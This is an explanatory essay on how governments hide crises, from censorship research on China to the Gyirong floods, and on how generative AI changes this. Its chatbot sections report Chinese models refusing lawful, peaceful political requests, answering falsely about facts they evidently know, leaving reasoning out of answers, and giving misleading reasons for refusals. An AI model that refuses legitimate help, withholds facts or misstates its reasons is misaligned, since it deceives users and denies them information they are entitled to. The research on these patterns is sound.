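# How generative AI changes states' ability to hide crises

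## How and why states hide crises

Governments have long tried to hide their failures and disasters from the public. A crisis here means any event or condition that would damage a government if its scale became widely known, such as a massacre, an epidemic, an economic slump or a leader who can no longer do the job. Hiding one used to require censors, obedient editors and people willing to write or stage a false account. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, can now do some of this work. How much that helps a government depends on which of these tasks were difficult before.

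### A flood on the Tibetan border

On the morning of 26 August 2026, a surge of water, ice, rock and mud came down the valley at Gyirong (Kyirong in Tibetan), a crossing between Tibet and Nepal, and swept away the port's immigration building in seconds. The floods killed hundreds of people along the border and left thousands missing, according to ABC News' *China exerts tight grip on information after floods* (2026). Security cameras recorded the surge, and the footage spread worldwide.

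Footage of the Tibet floods was harder to find inside China. Two days later, the BBC's Beijing correspondent, Laura Bicker, reported that the main state news bulletin had broadcast a single still frame (*Footage of Tibet floods isn't being shown in China*, 2026). Videos circulated on the platforms Weixin and RedNote until users could no longer open them, according to the China specialist Wanning Sun in UTS's *Barring access and promoting positive news* (2026). Officials refused foreign reporters' requests to travel to the area. State media focused on the army's rescue work, Xi Jinping's leadership and the premier's visit. The advocacy group Tibet Watch reports in *A Damocles sword over the deep valleys* (2026) that authorities also penalised a user who gave a higher number of missing people than the official one.

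The concealment was partial, and people still disagree about its extent. Some social media users responded to the BBC with screenshots showing that Chinese media had carried the same footage. Tibetan Review's *China suppressing information, silencing victims* (2026) reports that the government had taken a group of foreign media to the county by 6 September. When Sun wrote, no outsider had been able to verify the death toll.

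A government in this position has five methods to choose from:

- Censorship is removing information, punishing people who spread it, or adding friction, which makes information slower or costlier to reach without forbidding it outright.
- Flooding is publishing so much other material that the unwelcome information becomes harder to find.
- Distraction is drawing attention to another subject without disputing the unwelcome one.
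- Falsification is making or altering evidence so that it shows something that did not happen, such as a video of the port standing undamaged.
- Dismissal of true evidence is calling a genuine recording fake, for instance by attributing the security-camera footage to an AI video generator.

Observers described the deleted videos and the stream of rescue stories at Gyirong; the undamaged port and the blamed video generator are hypothetical. Flooding and distraction overlap, and the political scientist Margaret Roberts, interviewed in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), uses "flooding" for both. But flooding doesn't always draw attention away from the crisis. A thousand posts about soldiers carrying villagers to safety bury the casualty figures while keeping people's attention on the disaster, whereas news of a film star's divorce shifts it to something else.

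Persuasion is different from hiding a crisis. A government that persuades argues openly for its side of a matter the public can see, and its critics can answer. Russian spokesmen have often done this with bad economic news, blaming foreign enemies for the figures instead of suppressing them. The distinction is easy to miss in practice. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found almost no argument in the comments that Chinese officials post under the pretense of being ordinary citizens. Most observers had assumed these comments were meant to defend the government.

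Democracies and dictatorships both use the five methods. Roberts expects democracies to rely on flooding in particular, because free-speech law limits their use of punishment and friction but leaves them free to publish. For example, an elected government is flooding when it releases one damaging statistic among forty dull documents.

### Why hide what people already know?

Many people at Gyirong saw the flood or lost someone in it, and deleting a video does not change what they know. A government may still gain from deleting it, because whether people act on a grievance depends partly on what they expect others to do.

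Suppose that 100 households in a valley have each lost someone, that only the bereaved would protest, and that each household will march to the county office only if it expects at least 30 others to come. The government publishes no death toll. Each household knows of only ten other bereaved households nearby, so it expects at most ten others to march, and it stays home. As a result, nobody marches, even though enough households are willing to.

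Now someone sends every household the full list of the dead in a sealed envelope. Each household learns that 99 other families also lost someone, far more than 30, but it does not know whether those families got the list too. If it thinks they still know of only ten losses, it will expect them to stay home and will stay home itself. If someone instead reads the list aloud at a funeral that everyone attends, everyone knows the number and knows that the others know it. This common knowledge makes the march possible but does not guarantee it, because a household will still stay home if it expects its neighbours to do so for some other reason.

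Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, uses a four-person example to show that whether people revolt can depend on how their friendships are arranged, even when the amount of discontent and the number of friendships stay the same. Each person will revolt only if she is certain that at least three people, including herself, will take part, and she knows only how willing her own friends are. In the first arrangement, a square, Ann and Cat are each friends with Bea and Dan but not with each other. Ann knows that she, Bea and Dan are all willing, but she stays home because she doesn't know whether Cat is. If Cat were unwilling, Bea, who doesn't know about Dan, would count only two willing people and stay home. Ann therefore can't rely on Bea, or on Dan by the same reasoning, and everyone else is in Ann's position, so nobody revolts. If the four friendships instead form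 a triangle, with the fourth person connected to one corner, the three in the triangle revolt.

An older model suggests that very small interventions could be enough. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one after seeing one other person riot, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person who needed to see one rioter with one who needed to see two. Now only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the riot settles where F(r) = r.

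Chwe's work gives a reason to doubt the literal implication that one well-chosen arrest can prevent an uprising. The extreme fragility comes from assuming that people watch those who moved before them and never communicate back. When communication runs both ways, a revolt is sturdier. More information doesn't always favour the protesters, however. In the model of Jackson (2016), a population may coordinate on a revolt when people know either very little or a great deal about one another's wishes, but knowing the wishes of just a few others can make staying home the only stable outcome. Street protest has a special role in the same model because turning up takes enough effort or risk to show willingness, which a social media post may not do.

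King and colleagues infer from the pattern of Chinese censorship and fabricated comments that the government tolerates common knowledge of grievances but works hard to prevent common knowledge of collective action. They reason that people under unelected rulers already have many grievances, so one more is of little use to an organiser. Events in Zhengzhou, in central China, fit this well. Everyone there knew that a flood in July 2021 had killed passengers on the city's subway, and residents laid hundreds of bouquets at a station entrance. China Digital Times recorded that police put barriers round the flowers, people tore the barriers down in the night, and police put them back. The barriers made it harder to see how many people were mourning, though they hid no facts about the flood.

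The motive of preventing protest explains Gyirong less well. The user in Tibet Watch's account had posted a number and the word "heartbreaking", not a call to protest. Tibet may be a special case, since Beijing fears unrest there more than elsewhere. Sun also describes a general tightening since Xi took power in 2012. It may also be that preventing protest was never the only motive.

### Rulers who depend on seeming competent

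*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that in many present-day autocracies, much of the public does not want to remove the ruler because it believes he is good at his job. Threshold models, by contrast, usually start from people who want to remove their rulers but cannot organise. The rulers of these autocracies kill and imprison far fewer people than twentieth-century dictators did. They survive on a reputation for competence and manipulate information to protect it.

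*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal version. Citizens cannot observe whether the leader is competent, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a small, well-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can pay for propaganda, censorship, the elite's silence or more police, but this leaves less money for raising living standards. A crisis in this model is evidence of incompetence, and hiding it is one of several ways to spend a limited budget. The leader must also keep the concealment secret, because citizens who notice it will take it as evidence of incompetence too.

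Guriev and Treisman tested two implications on Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017, which covered about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used a university degree as a rough marker of the informed elite. In countries with a free press, graduates and non-graduates rated media freedom alike. As press freedom fell, non-graduates increasingly rated the media freer than graduates did, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than non-graduates did in authoritarian states, and more in consolidated democracies. General unhappiness does not explain their lower approval in autocracies, because graduates there were more satisfied with their lives than non-graduates. Still, the result is a correlation, and graduates may dislike autocrats for reasons other than being better informed.

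The theory helps explain which part of a disaster a government hides. When an earthquake killed more than 70,000 people in Sichuan in 2008, Chinese state television covered it live and kept updating the death toll. The clampdown that followed within weeks concerned the schools that had collapsed on their pupils. Badly built schools are much better evidence about a government's competence than an earthquake is, but they also gave bereaved parents a shared cause, so the case does not show whether reputation or fear of protest weighed more.

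The two motives usually coincide in massacres. Guriev and Treisman cite a count of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protesters between 1989 and 2011 that each killed more than 25 people. The violence brought more people into the opposition in 30 percent of the cases and led members of the security forces to defect in 17 percent. Rulers who govern by open fear may instead advertise their killings, as Muammar Gaddafi did when he boasted that his opponents had died on television. Elected politicians also want to look competent, and Guriev and Treisman concede that the boundary between a poor democracy and an informational autocracy is fuzzy.

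### From whom does the government hide the crisis?

States hide crises most obviously from the public, but also from elites and foreigners. Elites are harder to fool because they often see the failure at first hand, so a ruler tends to buy their silence or censor them. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage. A government has little control over what foreigners learn outside its borders. On the Nepali side of the flooded valley, reporters interviewed survivors freely, and families abroad demanded news of pilgrims missing in Tibet.

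Officials sometimes hide a crisis from their own rulers. After the Zhengzhou flood, Chinese government investigators found that city officials had deliberately impeded or withheld reports of up to 139 people dead or missing. More than a week after the flood, the city had reported 97 deaths to its superiors, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet; the final count was 380. Some of the gap may reflect bodies not yet found, but the investigators blamed officials for repeatedly underreporting until higher authorities had pressed them several times.

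"The state" is a loose term here, because the officials hiding a crisis may be local ones. China has 2,862 county-level divisions, each with officials who have careers to protect. King and colleagues think that Beijing lets citizens criticise local leaders online partly because it learns from the complaints. County officials who learn to hide their failures from the public may therefore also hide them from Beijing.

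### Which crises can people see for themselves?

How much a government can hide depends heavily on observability, which is how much people can learn about a crisis from their own experience rather than from the media.

| Who experiences it directly | Examples | What a government can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | Rising prices, power cuts | The national scale, the cause, how many others are angry |
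| People in one place | A massacre, an industrial accident, a flood | The event itself, from people elsewhere |
| A few insiders | A leader's illness, the first cases of an outbreak | The event itself, from almost everyone |

Guriev and Treisman count economic downturns among the main weaknesses of informational autocracy, because workers who lose their jobs know it without reading the news. But they don't know the national unemployment figure, and can't be sure that other people have seen it. Witnesses to a massacre know what happened, so the government has to stop their accounts and recordings from spreading. To hide a leader's illness, it may only need a few doctors and aides to stay silent, and some sign that he is still at work.

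Outside media can partly make up for low observability. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) compares 17,551 approval ratings of East German state media, from weekly surveys in 1989, with West German television coverage on the same days. Viewers who could receive the Western channels, and so could see what their own news left out, strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship.

A crisis can also move from one row of the table to another. An outbreak that three doctors know about in one month may have reached every family by the next, so concealing it does little more than delay discovery. A leader's illness, however, can remain known only to insiders for years.

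### What generative models can produce in late 2026

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of text, images or recordings to produce new material of the same kind. Given a typed instruction, the models available in late 2026 can write fluent prose in most major languages, make images that pass for photographs, imitate a particular person's voice from a short sample and produce short videos with matching sound. Text models can also work as agents that carry out long tasks, such as running a set of social media accounts, with little supervision. Anyone with a phone can use the commercial services, but their operators can refuse a request or close an account. Open-weight models, which developers publish for download, run on the user's own machines, where no company sees the requests. Governments can use both kinds, and some can also compel companies on their territory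 to help. Unlike private users, governments have official channels to publish through and often the power to remove whatever contradicts them. Because nearly anyone can use the software, however, a fake that flatters a government is not in itself evidence that the government made it.

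## Censorship and when it fails

A government can censor by frightening people, by inconveniencing them or by removing what they publish. In *Censored*, Roberts (2018) argues that the Chinese government uses fear sparingly and gets more from inconvenience, because fear has drawbacks that are easy to overlook.

Censorship by fear means forbidding certain statements and punishing people who make or read them. It works only if people notice it, but people who notice it learn that the government has something to hide. Roberts compared pairs of similar Chinese social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had deleted. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In a separate experiment, people who ran into a simulated block page while reading online were more likely to keep looking for articles on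 the same topic and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards.

This reaction is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to remove photographs of her house from the internet drew more attention to them. It happens in democracies too. France's intelligence agency allegedly asked Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, to remove part of an article, and the article became the most viewed on the site. Roberts finds that China uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and entertainers with large followings.

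Friction is less provocative because people often don't notice it. In 2010 Google stopped filtering its Chinese search results. The government blocked the unfiltered search page and slowed the company's other services, so only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Roberts (2014) interviewed young Gmail users for *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*. Most had moved to Chinese providers, and many didn't know that the government was causing the delays. A minority knew and kept using Google out of defiance. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013, though by some accounts its Chinese rival Baidu was already beating it.

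Friction doesn't block information completely. Anyone in China with some patience can get round the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. But in a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analysed, only 5 percent had ever done so. The rest mostly cited inconvenience, not knowing how, or having no reason to, rather than fear. Letting some people through may even suit the government, since it separates a small, sceptical group from the public that group would need to persuade.

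Roberts told The Monkey Cage that she counts the deletion of posts as friction too. But deletion also removes a particular piece of evidence, and it has traditionally needed a great deal of labour because someone has to find the post before too many people read it. Roberts found that online discussion of Tibetan self-immolations lasted longer when they happened at weekends, when fewer censors were working.

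### What Chinese censors deleted

Another, less obvious drawback of deletion is that it shows outsiders what a government worries about. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors had acted on them, then checked repeatedly for ones that had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and the researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors deleted about 13 percent of posts overall. On three topics that the researchers timed closely, most deletions came within a day.

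A topic's political sensitivity was a poor predictor of which posts censors would delete. Censors deleted 24 percent of posts on the topics that the researchers had expected to be most sensitive, and 16 percent on those they had expected to be least sensitive. The timing of the posts was more revealing. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers traced each of 87 bursts to a real event. They then compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. On average, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events with collective action potential, meaning events that might bring people together in the street. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policies and 4 points lower during those about other news.

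The researchers counted an event as having collective action potential if it involved a protest or an organised crowd, concerned someone who had organised protests before, or touched on the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to past protests. During three such events, censors deleted about 80 percent of posts, whether the posts criticised the government or supported it. On three controversial subjects without this potential, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 percent, again regardless of opinion. Censors left up a post that called a city government "shameless with greed" but deleted one that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes, because it discussed the bombing. They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

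The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors deleted heavily at all times.

Studies that collect published posts miss those that websites block before publication. To detect this blocking as well, King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014) and submitted them to 100 Chinese social media sites between April and July 2013. Each account submitted one post about an event with collective action potential, such as a protest, and one about something else. One of the two, chosen at random, supported the government and the other criticised it. Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the probability of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no consistent difference.

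The experiment also showed the theory's limits. Censors were no more likely to remove posts about an online-only protest or marches in Hong Kong than ordinary posts. The same was true of posts about official corruption that named particular leaders. In a separate collection of 82,280 posts about Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing bun shop, censors removed about 18 percent of the critical posts and 14 percent of the supportive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

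These results suggest that the Chinese government of the time was more willing to censor news of riots than news of economic downturns. Rising food and power prices were among the least censored events of 2011. This is consistent with censors deleting posts to prevent protest, but they may also have seen little point in hiding prices that every shopper could see. By contrast, censors heavily deleted posts about children with lead poisoning from battery factories. Some of these posts reported that hospitals were withholding test results. Villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers, so the event had collective action potential, but the deletions also hid a public health crisis. The data don't show which of these motivated the censors.

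There are other reasons not to read the finding as evidence that the government generally tolerates criticism. Neither study measured arrests, threats or the self-censorship they produce, which the first study's researchers thought were probably its most important omissions. The posts also date from 2011 to 2013, before much of the tightening under Xi. The penalty for posting a casualty figure after the Gyirong flood isn't enough to overturn two large studies, but it is a reason not to assume that censors in 2026 follow the rules of 2011.

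### Sudden blocks and sudden demand

On 29 September 2014, three days after protesters began a sit-in in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, apparently to keep pictures of the protests from reaching the mainland. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied how users responded, using 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Because the block was complete, anyone still posting from the mainland had to be using a VPN.

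Before China blocked Instagram, the sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day. Afterwards it contained 3,376, or 53 percent as many. The block worked on almost half the users, but the rest now had a way around the whole firewall. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram, though this depends on rough assumptions about how many users post and tag their location.

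Many of these people went on to websites that the government had blocked for years. The number of new Twitter accounts in the sample rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Almost 80 percent of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose too, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence on their own because they cover readers worldwide, but the rise came at the same time as the other increases.

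Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People evade a block to get their photographs back, and the tool they use also gives them access to other blocked sites. Unlike the Streisand effect, the gateway effect doesn't require anyone to be angry about the censorship or curious about what the government is hiding. Hobbs and Roberts expect it when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and the state rarely punishes people for evading the block. A government can avoid much of the problem by blocking a service gradually, as China did with Google, but in a crisis it may not have time.

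Access alone is not always enough to get people to read censored news. When the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting round the firewall, it changed little because few students sought out the censored news. Hobbs and Roberts cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that demand for such information is low. The Instagram users were different because they already wanted something the firewall blocked.

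A crisis can give people a reason to seek out censored information. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (Roberts 2020) uses the outbreak of COVID-19, among other events, to study when people try to get round the firewall. A later study by Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues found that more people in China got round it during the first lockdowns, and that they then read long-censored material unrelated to the epidemic. In Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel" of friction. The small obstacles that deter people with little interest in censored information are least reliable when a government has most to hide.

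### Cutting the connection

If friction is too weak and deletion too slow, a government can turn off the internet. This stops nearly everyone, including people with a VPN, from sending or receiving anything online. Iran did this in January 2026, while its security forces were killing protesters.

A shutdown stops a video from spreading but leaves it on the phone that recorded it, so the Iranian authorities also used fear. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone who had footage of the protests. A woman in Tehran watched cleaning crews wash blood off the streets of her neighbourhood but took no pictures because there were too many security forces around. Contacts in Shiraz sent out several photographs of blood on a pavement. The photographs show only the ground because raising the phone higher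 might have revealed the photographer.

Photographs like these are hard to use as evidence because they show neither who was hurt nor who did it. But the Human Rights Activists News Agency later compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown that names individuals. The shutdown and searches seem to have suppressed pictures much more effectively than memories of who had died. They also gave the government time and left a shortage of real images. Others later filled that gap with fakes, which made it easier to cast doubt on the real images.

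A shutdown is also probably the most visible form of censorship. People who find that their own and their neighbours' phones have gone dead can work out that the government is hiding something, and that others have worked it out too. This is a limited kind of common knowledge, because people still don't know how many have died or whether others will march, and they have just lost their easiest way of asking. Hobbs and Roberts cite research suggesting that media disruptions can nonetheless speed up protest by pushing people to talk face to face.

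Ethiopia's blackouts during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022 show how much a shutdown can hide from people outside the affected area. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Alimardani and Rigot think the government probably imposed the blackouts to hide atrocities. Members of the Tigrayan diaspora who passed on evidence faced campaigns to discredit them.

Habitual secrecy can also make people doubt a government when it tells the truth. When Israel was bombing Iran in June 2025, the Iranian government did not want to hide the civilian deaths. But after decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed that the authorities were exaggerating or inventing them, until they saw the damage for themselves.

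### Language models as censors

Until recently, censors had to read a post to judge what it meant, because software could only look for particular words. In their 2014 experiment, King and colleagues found that 66 of the 100 sites automatically held back some posts for review, apparently by matching them against lists of words such as "masses", "corruption" and "go on the streets". The sites held 40 percent of the researchers' posts this way, and 63 percent of those, or about a quarter of all the posts submitted, never appeared.

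This filtering was extensive but very inaccurate. Posts about protests were only slightly more likely to be held than others. Posts in favour of the government's anti-corruption policy were held more often than posts against it, because their authors used the word "corruption" more. Users can also evade a word list on purpose. Chinese speakers have long written "river crab" to mock the official policy of a "harmonious society", because it sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese. Searching for a word also finds posts that use it when discussing something else. When riots broke out in the town of Zengcheng, censors who searched for its name would also have found posts about its lychee harvest.

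Human readers made up for these failures. King and colleagues set up their own social media site to learn how censorship worked, and a software company advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those in government. In 2013 they had judged that no automatic method came anywhere near the censors' accuracy.

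That judgement no longer holds. A language model can apply a written instruction, such as "find posts about the Zengcheng riots, including jokes and indirect references", to a post that contains none of the expected words. It can also ignore unrelated posts about lychees. The model can run on weekends as well as weekdays, and when a new crisis begins, an official can change the instruction in a minute instead of guessing which words people will use.

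Even an accurate AI model will make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 concern a protest. A model that catches 95 percent of the protest posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will flag 95,000 protest posts and 198,000 harmless ones. Deleting them all would annoy many people who had written about something else, and Roberts found this kind of visible censorship to be counterproductive. The platform could instead pass the 293,000 flagged posts to human censors, who would then read about 3 percent of the day's posts rather than all of them. This is probably the more realistic use, and it would remove much of the labour that made deletion expensive.

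There is some direct evidence that people in China are building such systems. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked collection of 133,000 texts, with entries as recent as December 2024, for a language model that flags politically sensitive material. The instructions gave the highest priority to subjects including pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. Most of these are crises in the sense used here, and all can lead to protests, so the list fits both the older finding about collective action and a broader wish to hide failures. The files described their purpose as "public opinion work" but did not show who had built the system, how accurate it was or whether anyone had used it.

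## How chatbots can hide a crisis

People increasingly ask chatbots what happened instead of searching the web, which gives governments another way to hide a crisis. Search results tend to show signs that information is missing. Someone looking for the Gyirong flood on a censored search engine may notice that every result comes from state media, or that the links to videos are dead. A chatbot condenses its material into a few fluent paragraphs, which look just as complete when they omit the number of missing people. Chatbots that link to web pages preserve some of these signs, but only for users who follow the links.

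This kind of censorship is also harder for outsiders to count. King and colleagues could download posts and check later which had disappeared. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the person who asked the question sees a chatbot's refusal.

Because chatbot conversations are private, they can help hide a crisis even when the answers are true. A chatbot could tell each of 100 bereaved households the full death toll, but none would learn whether its neighbours had asked, just as if each had received the toll in a sealed envelope.

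### Four routes to a missing fact

Suppose a user asks how many people died at Gyirong. A chatbot could fail to tell them in four ways.

| Route | How it works | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Developers train the model to decline certain subjects | An apology, or advice to consult official sources |
| Trained omission or falsehood | Developers train the model to give an approved account | A fluent answer about the rescue, with no death toll or a false one |
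| Absorbed state media | The model learns from web pages that repeat government scripts | The government's account, possibly from a foreign company's model |
| Added filter | Separate software checks the question, the search results or the answer | An error message, sometimes in place of a half-written answer |

Unlike a refusal or an error message, an omission doesn't show the user that something is missing, and it can occur even when the model has the information. DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this reasoning contained material missing from the final answer, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3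 models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally answered correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts.

Companies add filters because training alone does not censor chatbots reliably. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. The researchers asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the companies' servers and their own computer. They found filters on questions, web search results and answers. The filters on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were not. Sometimes part or all of a censored reply reached the user's computer and appeared on the screen before an error message replaced it.

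### Tests of Chinese models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the broadest comparison of Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

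When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that the researchers scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers no more often than the American models, and some of the errors may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than censorship.

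Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refused more often than American ones simply because they had learned from different text. If so, the language of the question should strongly affect how often a model refuses. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one that predated China's rules on generative AI. These results fit the explanation that companies censor their models to comply with the government, but they don't prove it. ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its lower refusal rate instead.

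Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Their design comes closer to isolating the political motive because they wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests about China, but only 24 percent when the same requests were about a foreign democracy and 29 percent when they were about invented places. Kimi offered a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

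The models also refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government. This resembles the pattern that King and colleagues found in deleted posts, but the chatbots allowed less criticism, refusing 42 percent of requests for anti-government statements that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies refuse too much because the penalty for refusing too little is worse. If so, Beijing loses some of the complaints it uses to learn about local failures.

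These were requests for help with political activity rather than for facts, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots affect people's ability to act on a crisis than their ability to find out that it happened. The results also varied by language. In Chinese, the models refused outright less often when a request concerned China, but 23 percent of their political answers were deflections, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counts only refusals would miss these deflections.

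Frequent refusals can also look like caution about misuse. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 percent of those critical of China. Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models tested.

### State media inside foreign models

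A government can also influence models that it has no power to regulate, because models learn from web pages and governments publish a great deal of free text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, including Roberts, traced this influence through six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

Researchers searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public training collection, for text that overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was only 1.64 percent of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of this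 material just by excluding those sites.

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. When given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models reproduced the next ten between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time.

The researchers tested the effect of this material by training Llama 2 further on different kinds of Chinese text. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta whose original training included little Chinese. After 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer changed from calling China an autocracy to denying that it was one.

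The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. When the article appeared, Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer models, and the main patterns persisted.

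Only the Llama experiment directly shows cause and effect, and companies may train their models differently. The studies also measured how favourable answers were, not whether they left out a particular disaster. Still, a rescue story that hundreds of websites had copied could plausibly dominate a model's account of a flood. Chinese speakers abroad would receive that account too, even though Chinese censors can't delete what they read.

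American models also sometimes refuse political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from American companies and DeepSeek for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries, even though the researchers were asking from Australia. In Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material.

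Some models explained their refusals by citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries without mentioning that policy. A refusal can therefore mislead users about why the model refused. The Oversight Board could not determine the real cause, and neither its results nor those of Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American model. The board wants companies to tell users when a law or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country.

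### What governments require

China makes companies responsible for what their models produce. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines "social stability", phrases broad enough to cover an honest account of almost any crisis. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. According to official figures, 238 generative AI services registered in 2024.

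The regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse to answer. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) reports that about half of the questions the model must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These lists can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so in the first days of a crisis companies probably depend more on filters and on controlling what the chatbot finds when it searches the web.

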